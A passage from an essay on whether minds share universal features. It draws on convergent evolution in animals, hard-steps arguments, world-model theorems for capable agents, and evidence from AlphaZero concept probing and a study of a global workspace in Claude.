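Birds and mammals inherited a brain from a common ancestor, but the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) plausibly had no brain, according to *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023). Yet cuttlefish, like crows, will wait for better food. Octopuses navigate by memory, and at least one species makes portable shelters and carries them around for later use. These similarities are much harder to attribute to shared brain anatomy than those between birds and mammals.

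Cephalopods also challenge theories that intelligence comes from a complex social life. Some octopuses live close together and interact often, but others are far more solitary than crows or apes. Mussini reports that life in a complex and variable environment is the only one of the usual explanations for intelligence in birds and mammals that also fits cephalopods. Perhaps social life is one of several things that can make intelligence worth having.

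Dornhaus's *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* lists studies that report social learning, tool use, planning and reasoning by analogy in arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. An insect brain has something like 100,000 neurons, so at least the simpler forms of these abilities don't need a large brain.

Dornhaus also explains when the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks. Some cactus bees in the southwestern United States visit a single species of cactus and know by instinct what its flowers look like. Bumblebees can learn to get food from almost any flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but a young bumblebee wastes time finding out what a flower is. Instinct saves this time when the best behaviour stays the same for many generations, and learning doesn't help when the best behaviour changes too fast or too unpredictably.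 Learning evolves between these extremes, where the best behaviour changes but an animal's senses give it some idea of what to do.

This fits the pluralist view well, and so does the fact that an animal can have one ability but lack a related one. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own when the two differ only very slightly, but they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. Dornhaus notes that one cognitive skill is a poor predictor of an animal's others. But this evidence has the same limit as Sloman's insect examples, since it comes from animals that evolved for particular niches.

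In *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2025) propose that vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods separately evolved complex brains and cognition, and that a small set of shared traits made this easier in each case. The traits involve using vision to control movement, both through three-dimensional space and towards targets such as prey. The idea is plausible, since an animal that chases things has to track them and correct its own course.

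Other researchers challenged both the starting assumption and the conclusions. One charge was anthropocentric bias, since people may count a brain as complex when it does what human brains do. Coombs and Trestman reply that they mean aggregate complexity, which belongs to the whole system. This helps with the definition. They also defend convergence as an explanation in its own right, but three lineages are still very few, and a trait that came with complex cognition in all three could have been a cause, a by-product or part of what it takes to be an active animal. It would help to know how many lineages evolved the same traits and remained simple.

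Even if the proposal is right, it concerns how animals acquired complex minds. People who have been blind from birth reason well, so exercising intelligence does not require vision.

### Whether human-like intelligence would evolve again

None of these animals has built anything like a human civilisation. Biologists have long disagreed about whether this is because human-level intelligence is very unlikely to evolve. The answer affects how many independent cases of such intelligence we can hope to find. It wouldn't directly show which features matter to minds, since a feature can be hard to evolve and still be useful to any mind that has it.

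In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, the results would be radically different. In *Convergent minds*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton give examples of the accidents this view emphasises. Vertebrates might not exist if a small creature called *Pikaia* had died out, and mammals might never have become the dominant large animals if a meteor had not killed off most of the dinosaurs. However, Gould was mainly concerned with animals' body plans, and a world without vertebrates could still have intelligent animals with a different body plan.

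In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the philosopher Rachell Powell describes a "bundling fallacy", in which people assume that intelligence must come with a certain kind of body. Films usually give aliens a human shape, and she thinks *Arrival* makes the same mistake by giving them a body like an octopus's. She also points out that evolution doesn't always favor intelligence, since animals sometimes do better by being stupid and grazing on whatever is easy to reach.

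In a 2020 book that Mussini quotes, Powell himself argues that complex minds evolve repeatedly but that open-ended cumulative culture depends on accidents that are unlikely to recur on other planets. As far as anyone knows, such culture has evolved only once. New Caledonian crows may have a little cumulative culture, since their tools differ from region to region in ways that look like successive modifications of one design, but the process doesn't seem to be open-ended. Neanderthals may have had some too, but they are such close relatives of ours that they would hardly be a separate case.

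Powell's division is rather convenient for humans because it makes our minds part of a regular pattern in nature while keeping our culture unique. The pattern may partly reflect people's tendency to search the history of life for abilities that resemble their own and pay less attention to the many successful lineages without them. And an account of how natural selection *could* have produced similar minds repeatedly isn't yet evidence that it did. These doubts apply to the claim that evolution has a general tendency to produce minds like ours, but not to the counterexamples among birds.

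### The fossil record

Lineweaver thinks evolution has no tendency to produce human-like intelligence. He criticises what he calls the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, which holds that there is a niche for such intelligence and that some species will eventually fill it. The name comes from the film in which apes take over when human civilisation collapses. Supporters of the hypothesis point to fossil skulls, which show brains getting larger relative to bodies over the last 200 million years.

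Lineweaver replies that an elephant tracing its ancestors back in time would find that their noses got steadily shorter, and might conclude that evolution favours long noses. Any species that picks its own most extreme feature will find a trend leading up to itself. He argues that relative brain size mostly stayed about the same in the lineages that split off from ours.

This is a convincing objection to using the human lineage as evidence of a trend. It doesn't apply to dolphins and birds, whose brains also grew after they split from our ancestors. Lineweaver attributes those cases to shared genetic machinery, which gave related animals a limited number of ways to adapt. He also denies that a large brain leads to human-like intelligence, because dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and have not built a radio telescope.

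Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build a radio telescope, a definition he borrows from the search for extraterrestrial signals. It suits that search but is a poor way to compare minds, because building a telescope takes more than intelligence. Isaac Newton couldn't have built one with the technology of his time. Dolphins, as Lineweaver acknowledges, live underwater and have no hands, so their failure to build one is very little evidence of how they think.

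Mussini uses the fossil record to argue nearly the opposite. He says cumulative culture could start only once animals had high general intelligence, social life, tool use, and behaviour learned from one another. This combination took more than 500 million years to appear among animals. Then, by his count, it evolved at least eight times within the last 100 million years or so, in cephalopods, parrots, corvids, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Lineweaver had counted octopuses as a lineage that spent 600 million years without getting any further. Mussini answers that the most elaborate octopus brains evolved much later than the lineage itself.

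His explanation doesn't require evolution to favour intelligence. Suppose each lineage's intelligence drifts up or down at random but can't fall below zero. Most lineages will stay near the bottom, as Lineweaver observed, while the highest level reached gradually rises. If the number of lineages also grows, more of them will reach any given level. The repeated appearance of intelligence would then be weaker evidence that it is generally useful than if similar pressures had produced it each time.

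The count of eight is also generous. Three of the groups are primates, five are mammals and seven are vertebrates. If we count groups as independent only when their last common ancestor had no brain, two cases are left.

Mussini's best argument is about timing. He estimates that the Earth can support social, tool-using animals for about 1,300 million years in all, and cumulative culture appeared within about the first 100 million. If cumulative culture were extremely improbable but happened anyway, it would be about equally likely to appear at any point in that period. The chance of its appearing so early would be 100/1,300, or about 8 percent. That is some evidence against extreme improbability, though the 1,300-million-year estimate comes from models of the Earth's distant future.

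The other seven groups are evidence that cumulative culture does not evolve easily. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago and developed it in that time. Parrots have probably had most of its preconditions for 30 million years or more, and dolphins have had large brains for 15 to 20 million years, but neither has developed it. The speed of the human case may be misleading, because we could only have belonged to a lineage that succeeded. Dornhaus suggests that the human brain may have grown so large mainly because intelligence impressed potential mates, as a peacock's tail does. Success might then be rare because few lineages happen to develop that preference.

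### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter was more pessimistic. He argued in 1983, without relying on fossils, that intelligent observers usually take far longer to evolve than their stars last. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years, and Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetimes of stars. If observers usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If they usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an odd coincidence. The remaining possibility is that they usually take far longer, in which case most planets would run out of time, and observers on the few that didn't would tend to appear late.

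Later writers divided this long wait into "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. A typical list has five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. On planets where all five happened in time, their dates should behave like five random dates put in order. By current estimates, the Earth will be habitable for about 5.6 billion years in total, of which 4.6 billion have passed. Five random dates would divide 5.6 billion years into six gaps that average 0.93 billion. The actual gaps between the steps average 0.84 billion years, and about one billion years remain. The fit is good, but it is less impressive because different researchers choose different steps.

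Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give other reasons an event may look unique. Every other lineage in which it happened may have died out and left no trace, or the first lineage may have taken over the niche and prevented later ones from succeeding. They also attribute the long delay to changes in the Earth. People can't live permanently with less than about half of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only around 400 million years ago, after some 91 percent of the planet's history. If each step happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, none has to be improbable.

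They suggest that abilities similar to human intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. This could well explain why there are no Neanderthals today, but not why parrots and dolphins hadn't developed cumulative culture millions of years before humans existed to compete with them. Oxygen levels don't explain that either, since they had been high enough for hundreds of millions of years. The last step could therefore be improbable even if the earlier ones were not.

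Mills and colleagues describe a way to test the hard-steps model, though they don't claim to have refuted it. If the early steps are easy, telescopes should find oxygen in the atmospheres of many older Earth-like planets. Finding it would leave the human step untested, because algae alone can produce oxygen. Only signs of technology would reveal a second case of human-level intelligence, and we might learn almost nothing from them about the minds that made the technology.

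## Proofs that any capable agent must have certain features

A proof could establish something about minds that nobody has examined. If someone proved that every agent able to do certain things must have some cognitive feature, then the senders of an alien signal would have it too, as long as they could do those things. The claim would rest on logic and mathematics, the most general of Mariscal's grades of justification.

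But a proof covers only the cases that meet its assumptions. The rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, for instance, assumes a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. Similarly, a theorem about capable agents can be correct and still not apply to people, octopuses or extraterrestrials.

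### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, consider regulators, which keep outcomes steady while the rest of a system varies. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. He has to adjust his aim as the bird's path, the wind and the light change, so that the outcome is always a hit.

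They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, with one action for each state of the rest of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes. By shifting its choices a little, it could make the more common outcome even more common and the rarer one rarer. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Such randomness is unnecessary, and a simpler regulator would always pick the same action in that state.

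Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule a model because it maps states of the system onto actions. They conclude that the question of whether the brain models its environment is settled. Others have repeated the claim in this strong form. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* holds that every good regulator must be or contain a model of its system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) first presents the theorem as a result about what controllers must model internally, then gives the narrower statement.

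The theorem supports much less than this. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby accept that others may do just as well without being models. Their definition of "model" is also very weak. Suppose a covered water tank stays at the same level in all weather as long as its drain is shut. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the drain shut. This rule assigns the same action to every state of the weather, which makes it a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

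Even a rule that responds to the system needn't predict anything. "If it is cold, turn on the heater" is one such rule, and the purely reactive insects that Sloman described also act without predicting. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a heating system that always keeps a house at 60°C has perfectly predictable results but makes the house too hot to live in.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to save the idea by redefining "model". They were responding partly to artificial life researchers, who have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as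 it senses things. These beliefs depend partly on the observer, and another observer might attribute different ones.

This covers far more agents, and the theorem avoids the counterexamples because it requires very little of the agents it describes. Virgo and colleagues admit that the model may be trivial. Suppose the good states are those between 19 and 25 degrees. An unplugged thermostat in a cellar that stays at 20 degrees all year then counts as a good regulator. Nothing in the thermostat changes when the cellar changes, so no one could attribute an interesting belief about the cellar to it.

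### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could keep observing its surroundings and reacting to them without representing them. Engineers have since trained many capable agents without an explicit model. Richens and colleagues ask whether such agents can really do without a model.

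Researchers use "world model" for several different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators and learned simulators, among others. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates, accurate to within some margin of error, of the probability that each action in each state of the environment leads to each possible next state.

They make these assumptions:

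- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state of the environment and never chooses at random.
- A goal is a series of steps, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps in the longest series is the goal's depth, n.
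- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and an agent with a δ of 0.2 always has at least 80 percent of the best chance.

From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate any of the probabilities. If P is the true value and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

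The error shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals. If it can handle long enough goals, the estimate will be accurate even if the agent fails much more often than an optimal agent would.

### Finding a probability from choices

Suppose an agent can pull a lever, and each pull has a 0.7 probability of opening a gate. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left hand and then open the gate at most r times in 100 pulls, or raise its right hand and then open it more than r times. The hand it raises shows which outcome it thinks is more likely.

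The agent raises its right hand if r is 10, because it will almost certainly get more than 10 successes, and its left hand if r is 95. A perfect agent switches when r reaches 70. It raises its right hand when r is 69 because it has about a 55 percent chance of getting more than 69 successes. When r is 70, it raises its left hand because it has about a 54 percent chance of getting at most 70. The observer gets the probability of success by dividing 70 by 100, without seeing any pulls.

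This also works with much worse agents. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may choose the less likely option if that option is at least half as likely as the other, but the agent still has to switch somewhere between 68 and 72. The observer can complete the model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

A goal of a hundred pulls has depth 201, counting one step for the hand and two for each pull (getting to the lever and pulling it, then getting the right result). With n = 201 and P = 0.7, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with δ = 0.5. Halving either bound takes about four times as many pulls.

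An agent may not need to know about rare events. Suppose each pull has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the lever. If the observer asks about the number of breakages in 100 pulls, an agent that knows this probability will make the same choices as one that thinks the lever can't break. So even a perfect agent needs to know only about what matters to goals of the length it can handle.

None of this is true of agents that have only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues show that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any of the probabilities. If it wants a light to be on in the next moment and has two buttons that work equally often, pressing either is optimal, whether they work 90 percent of the time or 10 percent. If one button is better, the agent needs to know which, but not how often either works. An agent with longer-term goals can face a choice between aiming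 for at most 70 successes and aiming for more than 70, and it can't choose well without a fairly good idea of the probability of success.

### What the theorem leaves out

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes every environment where something irreversible can happen, including any where the agent can die. It also excludes Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell. The agent also has to do fairly well at *every* goal of the right depth, while an agent could get a high average on something like the Legg–Hutter measure and still fail completely at some goals.

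Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent breaks this last rule. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities, with an average error that fell from about 0.16 for the least trained agents to about 0.03 for the most trained. But these agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find an existing model. It doesn't show that agents built without one will turn out to have one.

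A sceptic could also object that hardly anyone wants to open a gate at most 70 times out of 100, so being good at such goals seems much the same as knowing the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens this objection by proving a similar result with simpler goals. Each goal is a choice between some number of successes in a row and some number of failures in a row. With the lever, a perfect agent would rather try for three successes (a chance of 0.343) than for one failure (0.3), but would rather try for one failure than for four successes (0.240). Those two choices show that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72. Wanting something to work three times in a row is a fairly ordinary goal, though wanting it to fail is less ordinary.

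A more important gap is that the theorem concerns agents that can reach many goals in one environment they already know, while general intelligence also involves coping with new environments. The agent has to raise a hand before it has ever pulled the lever, so someone who needs a few practice pulls can't meet the standard, however quickly she learns. If a newcomer does learn enough to meet it, she will have acquired a world model along the way. And if no agent can learn how some part of the world behaves, then no agent can reliably achieve long, complicated goals there.

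### Agents that act at random or can't see

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which hand to raise always has at least half the best chance of success, yet an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, agents that sometimes choose at random must still learn about their environment, although an observer gets a less accurate estimate from them.

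Another extension covers agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals are about what really happens, not what the agent observes, and because there is no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually find the lever and pull it 100 times. Only the first choice takes any knowledge, and the agent may reach its goal without ever knowing that it has.

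Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less than fast success. Animals have to find food before they starve, so the second point probably matters for most real minds. The extension is interesting mathematics but weak support for claims about creatures with poor senses and little time.

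### Coping with a changed environment

An earlier theorem, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), deals more directly with new environments. It applies to agents that keep doing nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to how their environment works. Such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what influences what. If the agent does as well as possible after every such change, the model is exact.

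A causal model contains more than a list of probabilities. Suppose that in two houses a switch turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. In one house the lamp triggers the fan, and in the other the fan triggers the lamp. The same actions have the same results in both, so an agent can reach any goal without knowing which house it is in. But if the lamp breaks, the fan will still work only in the house where the fan triggers the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude from cases like this that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

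This makes knowledge of causes a good candidate for a feature that all general intelligences share. How much of it they need depends on the range of environments they have to cope with. People often misjudge causes and still manage in many environments, which suggests that they meet the theorem's conditions for some kinds of change but not others.

### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's choices contain enough information for an observer to work out a world model. As they acknowledge, this does not show that the agent uses that information to plan.

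An agent that only looked up its moves in a table could give the observer everything needed to recover the probabilities without ever predicting anything. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. For each of them, the observer asks about 100 values of r, so a table with 200,000 entries could list the correct first move for every question. Another 400 entries could give directions from any state to any other.

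Whoever wrote the table must have used knowledge of the environment to choose its entries. The theorem does rule out competence that arises without such knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent itself can use that knowledge to predict anything.

One could add that no physical mind could rely on tables for long. The same small environment has 100 state-action pairs, and any set of them could be a target, which makes about 10^30 one-step goals. A mind that had to handle all of them couldn't store a separate answer for each, so it would have to work out its answers from something more compact, which might well be a model it can use. This is a good argument, but it assumes a limit on memory, which the theorem does not. It also leaves room for other compact methods, such as rules of thumb that are usually good enough.

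World models can support planning, imagination and reasoning about other minds. Richens and colleagues therefore suggest that simple goals might explain how these abilities arose in nature, without special pressure from an unpredictable food supply or a complex social life. But if the model exists only as a pattern in the agent's choices, the agent can't necessarily use it to imagine anything. The theorem also can't explain why natural selection rewarded long-term goals in some lineages and not in others, which theories about food and social life are meant to explain.

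Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. They might change the part that seems to represent the gate's position and see whether the agent then acts as if the gate had moved.

### Minsky's aliens

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky tried to draw much more detailed conclusions from the limits that all minds face. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that we could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He calls these arguments very weak, but they are worth taking seriously.

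His first argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. If a scene has 50 features that may each be present or absent, there are about a quadrillion possible scenes. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so its experience would be useless. A mind that divides scenes into objects can recognise those objects when they turn up again. It can also apply all its machinery to one part at a time, instead of needing separate machinery for every part.

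Minsky thinks people can treat a finished thought as a single piece of another thought, much as a sentence can contain one clause inside another, and so build very complicated ideas with little machinery. He doubts that aliens could have general intelligence without doing this. The studies of people with aphasia left open whether a mind could manage without structured representations, and Minsky offers a reason to think it couldn't that doesn't depend on speech.

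Minsky also expects aliens to break problems into subgoals, but his evidence for this is weaker. He relies on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory of how to solve problems by reducing them to easier ones, and says it is hard to imagine intelligence evolving without this method. Newell's list of what chess required seemed just as convincing until computers won at chess without most of the items on it.

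Minsky's second argument is that some ideas have no close neighbours. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined a few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most stopped, erased their data or repeated themselves forever. All the interesting ones kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regards this process as a precursor to counting, and argues that any mind that evolves by trying simple processes first will come across it long before any alternative.

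He adds that arithmetic can't be changed just a little. If we remove the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers. So if aliens have anything like arithmetic, it is probably the same as ours.

This argument is convincing about arithmetic itself but less so about how minds acquire it. Which programs are simplest depends on the choice of reference machine, as it does for Legg and Hutter's measure. Evolution also modifies existing bodies and brains rather than trying programs in order of length, and a short program may be hard to reach that way.

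Minsky's boldest claim connects objects with nouns and changes with verbs. An imaginary critic in his essay replies that Minsky might as well argue that aliens would speak English. The critic has a point, because a mind could keep track of objects and changes without two kinds of word for them, or any words at all. Minsky also accepts that his arguments may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about surviving and controlling their surroundings. If so, they apply to the first species to build a civilisation on each planet, but perhaps not to anything more capable.

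### Generality and human detail

The observer in the lever example uses only the agent's choices, so it gets the same probabilities from any two agents that make the same choices, even if one pictures the gate swinging open and the other solves equations. The world-model theorem therefore applies to agents however they are built, but for the same reason it can't establish what form a world model must take. The proof doesn't imply that other minds remember particular events or think about a few things at a time, as people do.

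More detailed conclusions need more assumptions. If we assume that a mind has limited memory and time, there is some support for Minsky's objects and subgoals. If we also assume that it lives for only a few decades and can't copy what it knows into another mind, Griffiths's reasons to expect language and teaching apply. With each added assumption, the features look more human and the argument covers fewer minds.

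The finding that capable agents have world models is still much more informative than the claim that they must somehow use information. The theorem relates how well an agent performs to how accurate its knowledge must be, and an observer can check this. But a proof that every general intelligence needs language would require assumptions strong enough to imply that conclusion and weak enough to hold for a solitary machine that never dies, and it is hard to see what those could be.

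## Evidence from artificial systems

Unlike crows, octopuses and people, computer programs have no nerve cells and did not evolve, so if a program has a feature central to human intelligence, common ancestry can't explain it. Researchers can also make a thousand copies of a program, disable a different part of each, and see what each copy can no longer do, which they can't do with people.

Ablation can be much more precise in a program than in a brain. A stroke damages whatever tissue it reaches, so Baldo and colleagues could not fully separate the loss of language from other damage. A programmer can choose what to disable, disable an equal amount of something else for comparison, and then undo both changes. Suppose a program solves 80 percent of a set of planning problems, but only 20 percent after researchers disable the part that holds its intermediate goals. If it still solves 78 percent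 after they instead disable equally large parts chosen at random, the program evidently uses its intermediate goals to plan.

Disabling part of a program, known as ablation, would tell us whether that program needs the part, but not necessarily whether others do. An arch falls without its keystone, but a steel girder bridge stands without one. The parts of a neural network adjust to one another during training, so disabling one can impair the network even if a network trained without it would work just as well. Ablation can also miss a feature that matters, because another part may compensate for its loss.

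### What copying does to the evidence

The main weakness of evidence from artificial systems is that the most general ones learned from humans. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. If it has some human cognitive feature, this may be because every general intelligence needs that feature, or because the model picked it up from people.

Suppose copying would give F to 90 percent of such models even if F were inessential. If F is universal, a generally intelligent model is certain to have it. Finding F in a model then multiplies the odds that F is universal by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A probability of 0.2 would rise to about 0.22, whereas finding F in a randomly chosen mind in the earlier example raised it to one third. Finding F in a hundred more models trained on the same writing would add very little evidence, because whatever led one model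 to copy F probably led the others to copy it too.

The 90 percent figure is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on the feature. It must be close to 100 percent for knowledge of grammar, because every sentence uses it. It should be lower for limited short-term memory, because a page of text doesn't show how many things its writer had in mind.

Language models' copying from humans can't explain why they lack something that people have, so copying, like shared ancestry, doesn't weaken counterexamples. For example, language models have never been hungry or had a childhood. Anyone who counts them as generally intelligent has to accept that a mind can exercise intelligence without either. But the models learned from people who had experienced both, so they don't show that intelligence could originally have arisen without hunger or childhood.

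Artificial systems differ a good deal in how much they take from people:

| System | What it learns from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text that people wrote | Most of what it knows, its design and its training goal |
| Image model | Photographs, often with captions | The choice of what to photograph, its design and its training goal |
| AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Games against itself | The rules of the game, its design and its method of searching through moves |
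| A robot that learns only by exploring | What its sensors record | Its body, its way of learning and whatever counts as a reward |

None of these systems is a completely independent case, because engineers can build in human features, and systems can also copy them. AlphaZero looks ahead because its designers gave it a search procedure, so this is not evidence that learning leads to planning. The table also shows a trade-off between range and independence from people. Language models can do by far the widest range of things but depend most on human data, while AlphaZero relies much less on people but can only play board games.

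### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible next move. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. The network starts with random settings and learns without human games. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network adjusts its estimates to fit the moves and results of those games.

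In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as anything a program can calculate from a position. The simplest, whether a player still has both bishops, has a value of 1 or 0. Others, such as how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move, are matters of degree. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring rules draw on human chess knowledge, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

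The network has 20 layers, and each layer turns a position into 16,384 numbers. For every layer and concept, the researchers trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. They adjusted the weights to match the concept as closely as possible on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on other positions. If the probe still works there, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. As controls, they trained probes to predict concepts from the raw board, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

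Researchers could recover many human chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal layers than from the raw board, though usually not perfectly. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. At first, its estimate of who would win depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

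People learned these ideas from one another over centuries, but AlphaZero was given only the rules, so copying can't explain the overlap. The game itself probably does. This supports the main premise of the universal view, that problems limit the range of good solutions. The overlap on king safety isn't very surprising, though, since a player who loses the king loses the game. King safety is also a concept about chess, not a capacity such as memory or planning, so the finding provides little direct evidence about which cognitive features all minds share.

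McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The network might contain the information without using it to choose moves, a possibility that the world-model theorem also leaves open.

Searching AlphaZero for concepts on a human list cannot reveal concepts missing from that list. If AlphaZero used a thousand concepts and people knew a hundred of them, the search could find all hundred and look like a complete success, yet miss the other nine hundred. The researchers also tried some methods that don't start from a list, but they describe those findings as preliminary.

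### Concepts that people had missed

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to find out whether people could learn them.

They represent a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a direction in one of the network's layers. To find one, they set conditions for the vector based on the network and on the lines of play that the search explored. A computer then finds the vector that meets these conditions and whose numbers have the smallest sum, ignoring plus and minus signs. This makes most of the numbers zero, which removes information unrelated to the concept. Many of the concepts they sought involve a plan that unfolds over several moves, which they would miss by examining only single positions.

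The researchers then applied two filters. To check that a concept was new, they compared the network's representations of AlphaZero's games with its representations of human games, and kept only vectors with information unique to AlphaZero's games. To check that it could be taught, they tested whether another AI system that didn't know the concept could learn it and use it to choose moves.

The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would continue attacking near the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples than before. The group was small, and some of the improvement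 might have come from practice with this kind of puzzle, but the grandmasters' comments also suggested that they understood the plans.

Even after centuries of study, human concepts did not cover everything there was to know about chess. Schut and colleagues found that many of the new concepts they extracted from AlphaZero combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from human chess principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

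The experiment gives less support to the idea that machines think in ways people could never follow. It was unlikely to find such support, because its teachability filter removed concepts that even another AI system couldn't learn. If AlphaZero has concepts of the kind *Xeno-Interpretability* warned about, built on distinctions that humans cannot draw, the filter would probably have removed them before any grandmaster saw them.

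### The global workspace

The best evidence from language models concerns the global workspace, a mechanism scientists first proposed to explain human consciousness. As you read, your brain controls your breathing and turns the lines on the page into words, but you can't report how it does either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts these processes with an image that comes to mind, which you can describe and think about.

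Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars put forward in 1988, is an account of consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the theory, describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors for functions such as vision, movement and language. These mostly work independently, but to solve an unfamiliar problem they have to share information. The brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, and on this theory, being conscious of something means having it broadcast in this way. This shared workspace holds very little at once, which is why people concentrating on something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Information also enters it suddenly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either spreads widely and lasts, which researchers call ignition, or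 dies away without the person noticing anything.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They began with reportability, calculating for each word in the model's vocabulary which direction in each layer makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. The averaging separates ideas that the model could put into words whenever they became relevant from those that affect its output only in one context. They call the method the Jacobian lens and use the term "J-space" for the small set of patterns it picks out. These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity.

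When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the J-space, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such replacements on 50 two-step questions with Sonnet 4.5, and in 70 percent of trials the model gave the answer that fitted the replacement.

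Most of this effect seems to depend on the J-space. On a larger set of 90 questions, the researchers divided the model's representation of the hidden concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to the expected one in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent. When they held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the success rate for the outside part fell to 6 percent.

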